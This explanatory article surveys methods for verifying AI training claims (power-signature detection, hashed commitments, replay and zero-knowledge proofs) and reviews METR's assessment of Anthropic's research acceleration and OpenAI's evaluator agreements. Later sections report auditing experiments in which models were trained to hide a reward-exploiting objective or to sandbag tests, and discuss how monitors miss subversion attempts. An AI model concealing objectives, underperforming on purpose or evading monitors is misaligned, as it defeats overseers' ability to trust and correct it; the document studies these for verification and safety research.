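power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × building overhead

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other uses in the building, so 20,000 chips need about 27.5 megawatts at full load. An inspector who knew the type of chip could reverse the calculation to estimate the number of chips from the power. But the inspector couldn't tell from average power whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

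Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the difference in how the power varies from moment to moment. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work through a batch of text at the same time, then exchange their results before starting the next batch. They draw about 30% less power while communicating than while calculating. The cycle repeats roughly once a second, so the power of the whole data centre rises and falls with it.

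Inference (serving customers) produces no such rhythm in their model, because requests arrive and finish at different times and the server changes the group of requests it is processing at every step. Power still fluctuates, often by more than in training, but the fluctuations are spread over many frequencies.

The inspector's meter has to be fast enough to record the cycle. If a cluster draws 20 megawatts for 0.7 seconds of each second and 14 megawatts for the other 0.3, a meter that averages over a full second will show a constant 18.2 megawatts. Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter should average over no more than half a second and take at least two readings a second. In their simulations, the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to about a third when the meter took one reading a second or averaged over one second.

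The cycle also changes speed during a run. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network connection can slow the entire cluster for seconds or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency therefore loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a frequency as it moves. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

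score = (sum of the strengths along the path − number of frequency steps) / number of frames

A frequency's strength in a frame is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its power to the frame's median power. A step is a change of 0.0625 cycles per second. If a path through three frames has strengths of 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2 and moves by one step, its score is (6.0 − 1)/3 = 1.67. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm at a score of about 0.91. Their example of inference scored 0.73, because no slowly changing path stayed strong for long.

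They tested the method on 200 simulated recordings with a large training run and 200 with inference instead. When the operator did not try to conceal the run, the method detected every run whose frequency varied moderately and 96% of those whose frequency varied most, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a steady cycle but only 23% of those whose frequency varied moderately.

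A false-alarm rate of 1% for every five minutes would still mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from successive recordings, which reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. In small-scale training, the most effective ways to conceal a run needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

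All the power recordings in these tests came from a computer model, because real measurements of whole data centres are proprietary. The training part of the model uses parameters from published studies, and the engineers who built it say its output looks like real power records. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with measurements. If power use during real inference rises and falls more regularly than in their version, the false-alarm rate would be higher. They also measured the power of a single A100, but it varied by only about 0.4% with each cycle, because a chip running alone doesn't have to wait for others. They plan to repeat the test on a real group of chips with an external meter.

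Other equipment and other kinds of work can have a similar rhythm. Whenever the load varied, the A100's power management produced its own cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times a second. Companies also run large batches of inference in which the chips work in step, for example to evaluate a model. An inspector could list each building's known rhythms and discount them, but would need access to the equipment to make the list.

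Sensors closer to the chip can separate training from inference more directly. In an experiment cited by Kimpson and colleagues, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables, took readings millions of times a second, and distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. An international inspector is less likely to be allowed to do this than to put a meter on a building's power supply.

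Detecting a training run is enough if the operator has promised not to train at all. If the operator may train up to 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, the inspector also has to estimate how much compute was used. A power meter could provide two inputs for the hardware method, the days of training and an approximate number of chips. For 27.5 megawatts of H100s training continuously for 90 days, the estimate would be the same 4.7 × 10²⁵ to 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP as before, if the inspector knew the precision and nothing else ran in the building. Kimpson and colleagues caution that total energy gives only a weak bound on the computation when the operator is trying to mislead the inspector.

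Also measuring the chips' memory use and the traffic between them could narrow the estimate. Suppose this brought the median error in the FLOP estimate down to 10%. If the errors were roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ would be enough to be 95% sure that a run had exceeded 10²⁶, compared with 3 × 10²⁶ for an estimate that Epoch labels "Confident". But an inspector would need access to the machines to take these measurements, and with that access could also ask for records of the run and recompute parts of it.

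## Proofs and replay of the training run

A developer can let an outsider check how it trained a model without publishing its data, code or weights. The developer locks its training records so that it can't change them later. The outsider then picks parts of the run at random, and someone repeats those parts to check whether the results match the records. In the most private versions, the outsider learns only whether the records passed.

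### Commitments

The developer can make later changes to its records detectable with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. If a developer publishes the hash of its training data on 1 June, which cryptographers call a commitment, the public learns nothing useful about the data, but the developer can't claim in July that it used a different dataset. If the hidden value is short, such as a loss of 0.71, outsiders could hash every plausible value until one matched, so the developer has to add a long random number before hashing.

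For a training run, the developer commits to the data, the code and its settings, the starting weights, and the checkpoints it saves. It can combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single hash covers all of them. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove later that one record was among a billion, the developer needs to show only that record and about 30 hashes.

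A commitment doesn't stop a developer from inventing a false history that ends in the same weights. The developer could claim "random" starting weights that were already close to the final ones, or craft training examples that push the model in a chosen direction. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (2023), block both tricks by deriving the run's random seed from the data:

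seed = hash(hashes of all training examples, plus a random number)

The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer alters one example to steer the model, the seed changes, which also changes the starting weights and the order of the other examples.

### Random checks

The stretch of training between two checkpoints is a segment. A segment is true if training from the first checkpoint on the committed data leads to the second. If a fraction s of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

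1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 5% of the segments are false and the verifier checks 60 at random, the probability that it finds no false segment is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so it catches the developer about 95% of the time. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run. If the run has 10,000 segments, repeating 60 of them takes 0.6% of the original computation.

Rarer fraud takes many more checks to detect. For the same 95% chance of catching it, the verifier needs 299 checks if 1% of segments are false and almost 3,000 if 0.1% are. If only one of 10,000 segments is false, 60 checks would miss it 99.4% of the time.

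Choi and colleagues describe a developer that trains a model on forbidden data and then attaches the later part of that run to the early part of an innocent one. Only the segment at the join is false, but the final model has learned from the forbidden data. Replaying random segments would probably miss it, so they also recommend a low-compute check of every segment. The weights usually change much more at the join than anywhere else, so the verifier can tell which segment to repeat.

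The formula also assumes that the developer can't predict the draw. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, uses randomness that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the next block of a blockchain. The developer also must not be able to redraw. With a 4.6% chance each time, a developer that could discard unlucky draws would need about 22 attempts on average to escape. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore counts an abandoned attempt as a failure.

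### Replay within a tolerance

Whoever repeats a segment needs the real data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer loads its files there, and the cluster checks them against the published hashes, repeats the chosen segments and reports only whether they passed.

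Even an honest replay rarely gives exactly the same weights. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Different types of chip add numbers in different orders, and the same chip can use a different order from one run to the next. The rounding differences grow as training continues.

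The verifier therefore has to accept approximate matches. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error by dividing the distance between the replayed and claimed weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 10 units and the replay ended 0.02 units from the claimed endpoint, the error is 0.2%. A tolerance below 0.2% would reject this honest segment, and a very loose one could let tampering go undetected.

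*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance by experiment. The system is for companies that pay a cloud provider to post-train an open model. Su, Yao and colleagues repeated honest training on ten types of GPU and recorded how much the gradients differed. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that training would make to each weight. They compare the whole spread of differences, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights.

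To test this, they acted as a dishonest provider that knew the tolerance and tried to make the model give chosen wrong answers without exceeding it. On Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, with 2,000 training steps between checkpoints, the attack always succeeded against a limit on overall distance and never against the gradient test. Benchmarks would not have exposed the attack. In another experiment, an attack that didn't have to stay within a tolerance changed all ten of its target answers in an image model, while the model's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

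Honest developers can also fail these checks. In one test by Su and colleagues, up to 0.43% of honest checks exceeded the tolerance before any safety margin was added. At that rate, an honest developer would fail at least one of 60 independent checks about 23% of the time. Su and colleagues then tripled the tolerance, and no honest interval failed in their main attack tests, but up to 1.1% still failed when they calibrated on one dataset and checked training on another. A single failure is therefore a reason to repeat the segment on other hardware before accusing the developer.

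The alternative is to make the chips add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. The overhead can be much higher when a developer splits each layer of a model across several chips, because the existing settings that guarantee a fixed order then reduce communication speed between chips by 64% to 89%.

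### From Shavit's design to current systems

In a 2023 paper, Shavit proposed a design for enforcing rules on large training runs but reported no experiments. He built on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method by Hengrui Jia and colleagues that lets a developer prove it did the work of training a model. Shavit's problem is harder because a developer hiding a forbidden run might be willing to spend more on forging a record than the training cost. He left open how to check the record securely.

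Choi and colleagues worked on the part that concerns data, which they call proof-of-training-data. They found that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. For each passage they calculate

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

If a model's loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 3.1 on a training passage, its memorisation of that passage is 0.1. In a true record, this memorisation should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage. Testing 1% of the data in every segment takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, so the verifier can reserve replay for segments that look suspicious.

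In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this test could distinguish complete segments from ones that left out as little as 5% of the declared data. It can't find extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. Adding 50% more text of the same kind to a segment had no visible effect on memorisation, though it moved the weights further than expected. Choi and colleagues concede that small additions to a few segments would escape both tests.

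Training Witnesses describes a checking program that runs on the developer's machines and repeats parts of the run during training. For every update of the weights, the program records hashes of the data and the optimiser's state (the running averages that training uses to choose its next step). It also records a "sketch" of the weights, made by projecting them onto fixed random directions. It then repeats about 1% of the updates, and the developer can't predict which ones. The verifier only has to check the record, without retraining anything. The system also limits the size of the training code, since a developer could otherwise hide undeclared text inside it.

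Liu and Sharma's mathematical guarantee is much weaker than their test results. They detected nearly all data tampering on the scale of known poisoning attacks. But for a change to the weights that leaves the sketch and the optimiser's state unaltered, the guaranteed chance of detection per update is only

share of updates repeated × share of weights changed

For a developer that changes 100 of 100 million weights in this way, the guarantee is 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in 100 million. Such a small change may be useless to the developer. When Liu and Sharma tried to optimise a model of that size to evade the sketch, they couldn't change its answers meaningfully without triggering detection, though a better attack might exist.

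A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else, so the verifier would not need to see the data or trust a program on the developer's machines. Existing systems are too slow for training. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 250 seconds, so a million such steps would take about eight years on the same hardware. These systems also convert the model to a different kind of arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

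Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose instead proving only a random sample of steps, using the chips' own arithmetic. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and model design, and the chips hash intermediate results as they train. An auditor's device separately hashes the traffic between servers. When the auditor picks a step, the developer reruns it and proves that the results match both sets of hashes. Without the device, a developer could fabricate consistent hashes for a computation it never ran. The researchers estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away and list 13 unsolved problems.

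| System | What it checks | Largest test | Extra cost | Errors | Trust still required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | whether a large run broke a rule | none | not measured | not measured | logging software on the chips, a register of chips and a trusted cluster |
| Choi and colleagues | which data produced the weights | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus replays | misses small additions of data | the verifier must keep the data, code and weights secret |
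| Liu and Sharma | that the declared data and code produced the weights | 2 billion parameters | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | near-certain detection of large-scale tampering, but a weak guarantee | the developer can't alter or imitate an obfuscated program on its own machines |
| Su and colleagues | that a provider followed the declared post-training | 4 billion parameters, usually with about 25 million or fewer being trained | 14.3% more compute | no tested attack succeeded, and up to 1.1% of honest checks failed | an honest majority of verifiers, who also see the data |
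| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | that pretraining followed a secret specification | not built | 2% to 10% during training (estimate) | not measured | the auditor's device on the network |

The 14.3% for Su and colleagues' system covers five verifiers who each repeat 25 of the 500 intervals in a run of a million steps. If 5% of the intervals were false, they would catch at least one about 73% of the time. The system offsets the remaining risk with a deposit that a cheating provider loses. Under Su and colleagues' formula, if a breach were worth $1 billion to a developer, the penalty would have to be about $370 million, even ignoring any savings on training. This could work for a cloud provider, but governments might not accept a 27% chance of missing a dangerous model, however large the penalty.

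None of these tests is close to frontier scale. Llama 3.1, a large open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as Liu and Sharma's largest model. Storing just 100 of its checkpoints would take 81 terabytes.

### Proving a loss

To accept a claim that a base model has a loss below 0.80, a verifier has to know that the developer tested the same weights it trained. Current methods can establish this, at least for small models. The hash of the tested file must match the hash of the final checkpoint, and the replays connect that checkpoint to the start of the run. A trusted cluster could then compute the loss and release only that number.

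A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove the loss without revealing the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that a system called zkLLM can prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At that speed, a test of 1,000 passages would take at most about ten days. Measuring a loss requires far fewer passes than training, so proofs of loss could become practical long before proofs of whole training runs.

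The verifier also has to know that the test text was not in the training data. Training Witnesses hashes every run of tokens of a fixed length, so the verifier can look for the test text among the hashes without reading the rest of the data. But the hashes match only exact sequences, so a developer could defeat them by renaming a variable often enough in a copied program. The memorisation test could help, because this time the verifier knows which passages to check. If the loss on the test text suddenly fell between two checkpoints while the loss on similar text did not, the model had probably trained on a copy.

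A leak lowers the measured loss, so a developer under a limit has no reason to want one. The developer would be more likely to train the model to do badly on the test, as in Larsen and colleagues' example of the missing letter Z. Replay would not expose this, because it confirms only that the developer followed its declared code. Someone would also have to read the code, which is difficult in a system designed to keep the code secret.

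Base models are easier to verify than finished models. Choi and colleagues' protocol requires the developer to fix the data in advance, which is possible in pretraining but not in RL, because the model generates much of its own data during RL. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave out RL, along with mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now use. A developer could therefore prove a claim about pretraining loss sooner than it could prove how it trained a finished model with a given ECI score.

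### Excluding undeclared runs

None of these proofs can rule out that a developer has a better model it didn't declare. A commitment covers only the records that went into it. Shavit says companies could publish hashed records of all their large runs and still have trained other models in secret.

One true record can prove that a run crossed the threshold, but proving that no run did requires accounting for everything the developer computed, including on chips it rented or never disclosed. Suppose a developer proves that a run ended at a loss of 0.71, just above a threshold of 0.70. It could then copy the final checkpoint to another cluster and continue training until the loss reached 0.69, without making any statement in the original proof false.

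Shavit's solution is to start from the chips. Software on each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days. Inspectors would then pick chips at random from a register and require the developer to match every hash to a declared run. A hash with no matching run would be evidence of a secret one. The chance that one inspected chip exposes a secret run is

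share of chips in the run × (1 − e^(−hashes per day × days))

For a company with 100,000 chips that uses 5,000 of them for a secret 30-day run, this is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%. Inspecting 48 chips would catch the run about 90% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for false segments, but the inspector samples from all the company's chips instead of from one run's record. If the same 5,000 chips were hidden among 10 million worldwide, inspectors would need to examine about 4,850 for the same chance of catching the run.

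Shavit estimated that detecting any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But his guarantee covers only the chips that the developer lets inspectors monitor. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips that may lack the necessary security features. He would also exempt some chips, because inspectors can't yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

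Other evidence could cover some of these gaps. A power meter could detect training in a building where the company declared none, and evaluators inside the company could search its records for undeclared models.

Undeclared runs would be harder to rule out under a limit on loss than under a limit on compute. Inspectors enforcing a compute limit know how large a forbidden run must be and can choose the number of inspections to match, but with a loss limit, the smallest forbidden run shrinks as algorithms improve. If a developer could reach a loss of 0.69 with a third of the chips, inspectors would need to check about three times as many chips to have the same chance of finding the run. They could not tell how many inspections were enough without knowing how efficient the developer's secret algorithms were.

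## Evaluators working inside the developer

Replay can confirm that a developer's declared records are true, but it can't find the records the developer left out or show why progress sped up. Outside evaluators can investigate both if the company lets them work inside it. Without that access, they have to rely on public documents, which usually contain too little to check.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tested whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers, using only the information released with each claim. Only 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable on a six-field reproducibility rubric. The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what the developer had used to run it. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and a different choice of claims could give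 quite a different percentage.

Developers can fix vague wording and missing procedures by writing more carefully, and Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address these failures. But outsiders would still lack the private code and base models they need to check, for example, OpenAI's losses.

### Anthropic's threshold for research speed

During its eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, METR tried to measure how much the company's progress had sped up:

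acceleration = current rate of improvement / rate from March 2024 to October 2025

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. At a factor of 2, the company would make as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

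Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR could read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is below 2, but nobody can measure research speed to within 0.03. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

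According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

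In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR considered the survey little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research also showed that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In the autumn assessment, METR's main public evidence was benchmark scores instead.

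### The trend with and without unreleased models

METR measured progress with Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. As hugobowne explains, Anthropic detects acceleration by fitting two straight lines to its models' scores over time, one on each side of a bend in the trend. The acceleration is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an acceleration of 1.9 with the bend at October 2025.

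Anthropic had published lower estimates in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. thezvi recalls that the Opus 5.5 card, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a figure of at least 1.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference between METR's figure and the one in the Haiku 5.5 card to METR's use of data from newer, unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results of METR's alternative analyses.

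| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |

Readers can attempt a rough version of this calculation with the AECI scores Anthropic published in December. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 eight months later, a gain of about 16 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have reached 151 by October 2025. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026 and scored 179.4, so from that projected 151, the released models gained about 26 points a year, or 1.7 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in the same month, which gives about 33 points a year, or 2.1 times the earlier rate.

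The difference between 1.7 and 2.1 could come entirely from how Anthropic dated the models. It dated Fable 5.2 by its release, but the internal model by a month by which it existed. If Anthropic released the internal model three months later, the same calculation using its release date would also give 1.7. A fair comparison needs the same kind of date for every model. METR had access to a suitable one, which Brinsa describes as the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees.

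The result also depends heavily on the level in October 2025. If Anthropic's models had reached 155 by then instead of 151, the earlier rate would be about 19 points a year, and the acceleration with the internal model would fall from 2.1 to 1.5.

Unreleased models also help to show whether progress sped up or jumped once. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models can argue that scores jumped with Mythos but otherwise rose at the old rate. If that were so, Anthropic's internal models should have gained about 4 points between August and November, but the three on the December chart gained 10.5. Three models are a small sample, but METR had also found that newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the models behind METR's findings, codenamed Model 2, Model 3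 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Taken at face value, with errors spread on a logarithmic scale around 1.9, it implies roughly a 40% chance that the acceleration exceeded 2. But different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says most of them fit the data about equally well.

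Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later increase. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. This range isn't a formal confidence interval and applies only to well-specified tasks. METR is less sure about work with no clearly correct answer. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so they are unlikely to have simply found what they were looking for.

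### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. By October 2026, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty.

The people METR interviewed gave different explanations for the speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Outsiders can't see some of the evidence that METR used to choose between these explanations.

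The 80% matters because a threshold could refer to total acceleration or only to the part that AI causes. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. Total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 times before AI's part reached 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and the company's policy. METR's figures support her view if the threshold refers to total acceleration, but less clearly if only AI's contribution counts.

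In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees reported a much larger effect on their own work, estimating that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

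Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, overall progress might only have doubled. Suppose that without AI, 60% of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and 40% goes on waiting for training runs. With AI, the project takes 0.60/12 + 0.40, or 45%, of its former time, so it is about 2.2 times as fast.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy keeping its AI assistance or losing all of it and having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

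Outsiders can also try to infer research speed from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of each researcher. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025.

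A simple model shows why this assumption matters. Suppose research output is proportional to code^a × (other work)^(1 − a), where a is the importance of code. If a is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output. But if half of the new code is padding, useful code has risen only fourfold and output by a factor of 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. He notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

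### What Anthropic withheld

Bot Mutiny reports that METR had about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment and held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Besides benchmark scores and training metrics, METR saw figures on headcount and on spending on AI agents, and learned which staff had contributed which advances. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and some topics were excluded from the interviews.

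METR neither requested nor received permission to test the unreleased models, so the scores for those models come from Anthropic. The accuracy of METR's calculations therefore depends on the data it received. An evaluator could reduce this dependence by rerunning a few randomly chosen benchmarks or replaying parts of a training run.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication. METR says some of these redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. The public version has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. It also includes METR's conclusion that it saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks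 changed several times as it received more information.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defends the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and risk showing other developers how to go faster.

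Readers can compare METR's public numbers with Anthropic's system cards and with the scores it published in December, but they can't check the 80% figure or whether the hidden evidence supports 1.3 better than 3. Running public benchmarks on released models would help only a little, because most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal, and hugobowne warns that the index's scores are not directly comparable to Epoch's public ones.

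METR published criticism, which is some evidence that Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions. The company had little to gain from METR's statement that its August report understated the acceleration. The finding of rapid progress is less clearly against Anthropic's interests, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and investors may like fast progress.

A second group of evaluators could make its own estimate from the same evidence, which would show how much of the result depends on METR's judgement of ambiguous evidence. thezvi reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let at least some people outside the company compare the full report with the public one.

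### Experiments on how much access helps

METR could not test its conclusions against a known answer. In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an experiment that had one. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a secret objective and asked teams that didn't know the objective to find out what was wrong with the model.

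Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during RL. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors and to conceal its objective when asked about it. The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about.

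Four teams had three days to investigate. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions through an API and did not find it.

This result favours deeper access but is weak evidence by itself. If access made no difference and one of four equally good teams was bound to fail, the API team would have failed 25% of the time. The training data also contained the invented documents, so a team could find them by searching for the right words. If a model acquired an unwanted objective by accident, the training data might not describe that objective.

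Later versions of the game show that access alone doesn't guarantee success. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search data and examine the network's internal activity. It found the objective 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many parallel investigations. Other researchers reproduced the model using Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, so that people outside Anthropic could study it.

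AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, complicates the case for internal access. An AI investigator did best with tools that generated a wide variety of questions for the model. Tools for examining the model's internals helped in some cases but were less effective overall. Success also depended strongly on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour and trained the model to hide it.

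In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published the results of a game that is closer to the problem of a developer that wants to seem below a limit. One team trained some models to score deliberately low on tests, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct answer restored these models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it could lead to false accusations. Evaluators who want to use this method need permission to train the model, which access to an API or company records does not include.

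### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. thezvi quotes the terms and describes the organisations' assignments. Among the four, Transluce studies how to evaluate AI systems, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models.

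| Evaluator | Subject | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers; six people for four months |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, including failures that existing tests missed | checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run |
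| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers; six weeks |
| Goodfire | monitoring and debugging of training runs | analysis of model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will test the claims that OpenAI's training did not incentivize subversion, that strong evaluations do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

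The claim about training is negative, like a claim of compliance with a limit, so a single training task that rewards a model for evading oversight could disprove it. If five of 5,000 tasks had this flaw and Apollo read 300 at random, it would have only about a 27% chance of finding at least one. Apollo will also see flagged behaviours and records of changes made during training, which should help it choose tasks more likely to be flawed.

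Without knowing how many attempts the monitors miss, it is hard to judge whether models have attempted subversion inside OpenAI. If monitors catch half of all attempts, a model that made four independent attempts would go undetected about 6% of the time. If they catch one in ten, it would go undetected 66% of the time. A clean record is therefore strong evidence only if Apollo can show that the monitors work well, which it could test by having a model attempt subversion on purpose.

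Apollo will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

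Apollo's redaction terms are stricter for the developer than those METR had at Anthropic, where the company could remove any nonpublic information. But the rule on conversations gives OpenAI considerable power over evidence that exists only in what employees say. If a researcher told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the statement out of the report by declining to attest. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

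As OpenAI describes them, none of the four assignments includes checking the pretraining losses it published six days later. To check those losses, evaluators would need the base models and the held-out code, but METR's first assessment covers checkpoints from an RL run.

### The dispute over the September promise

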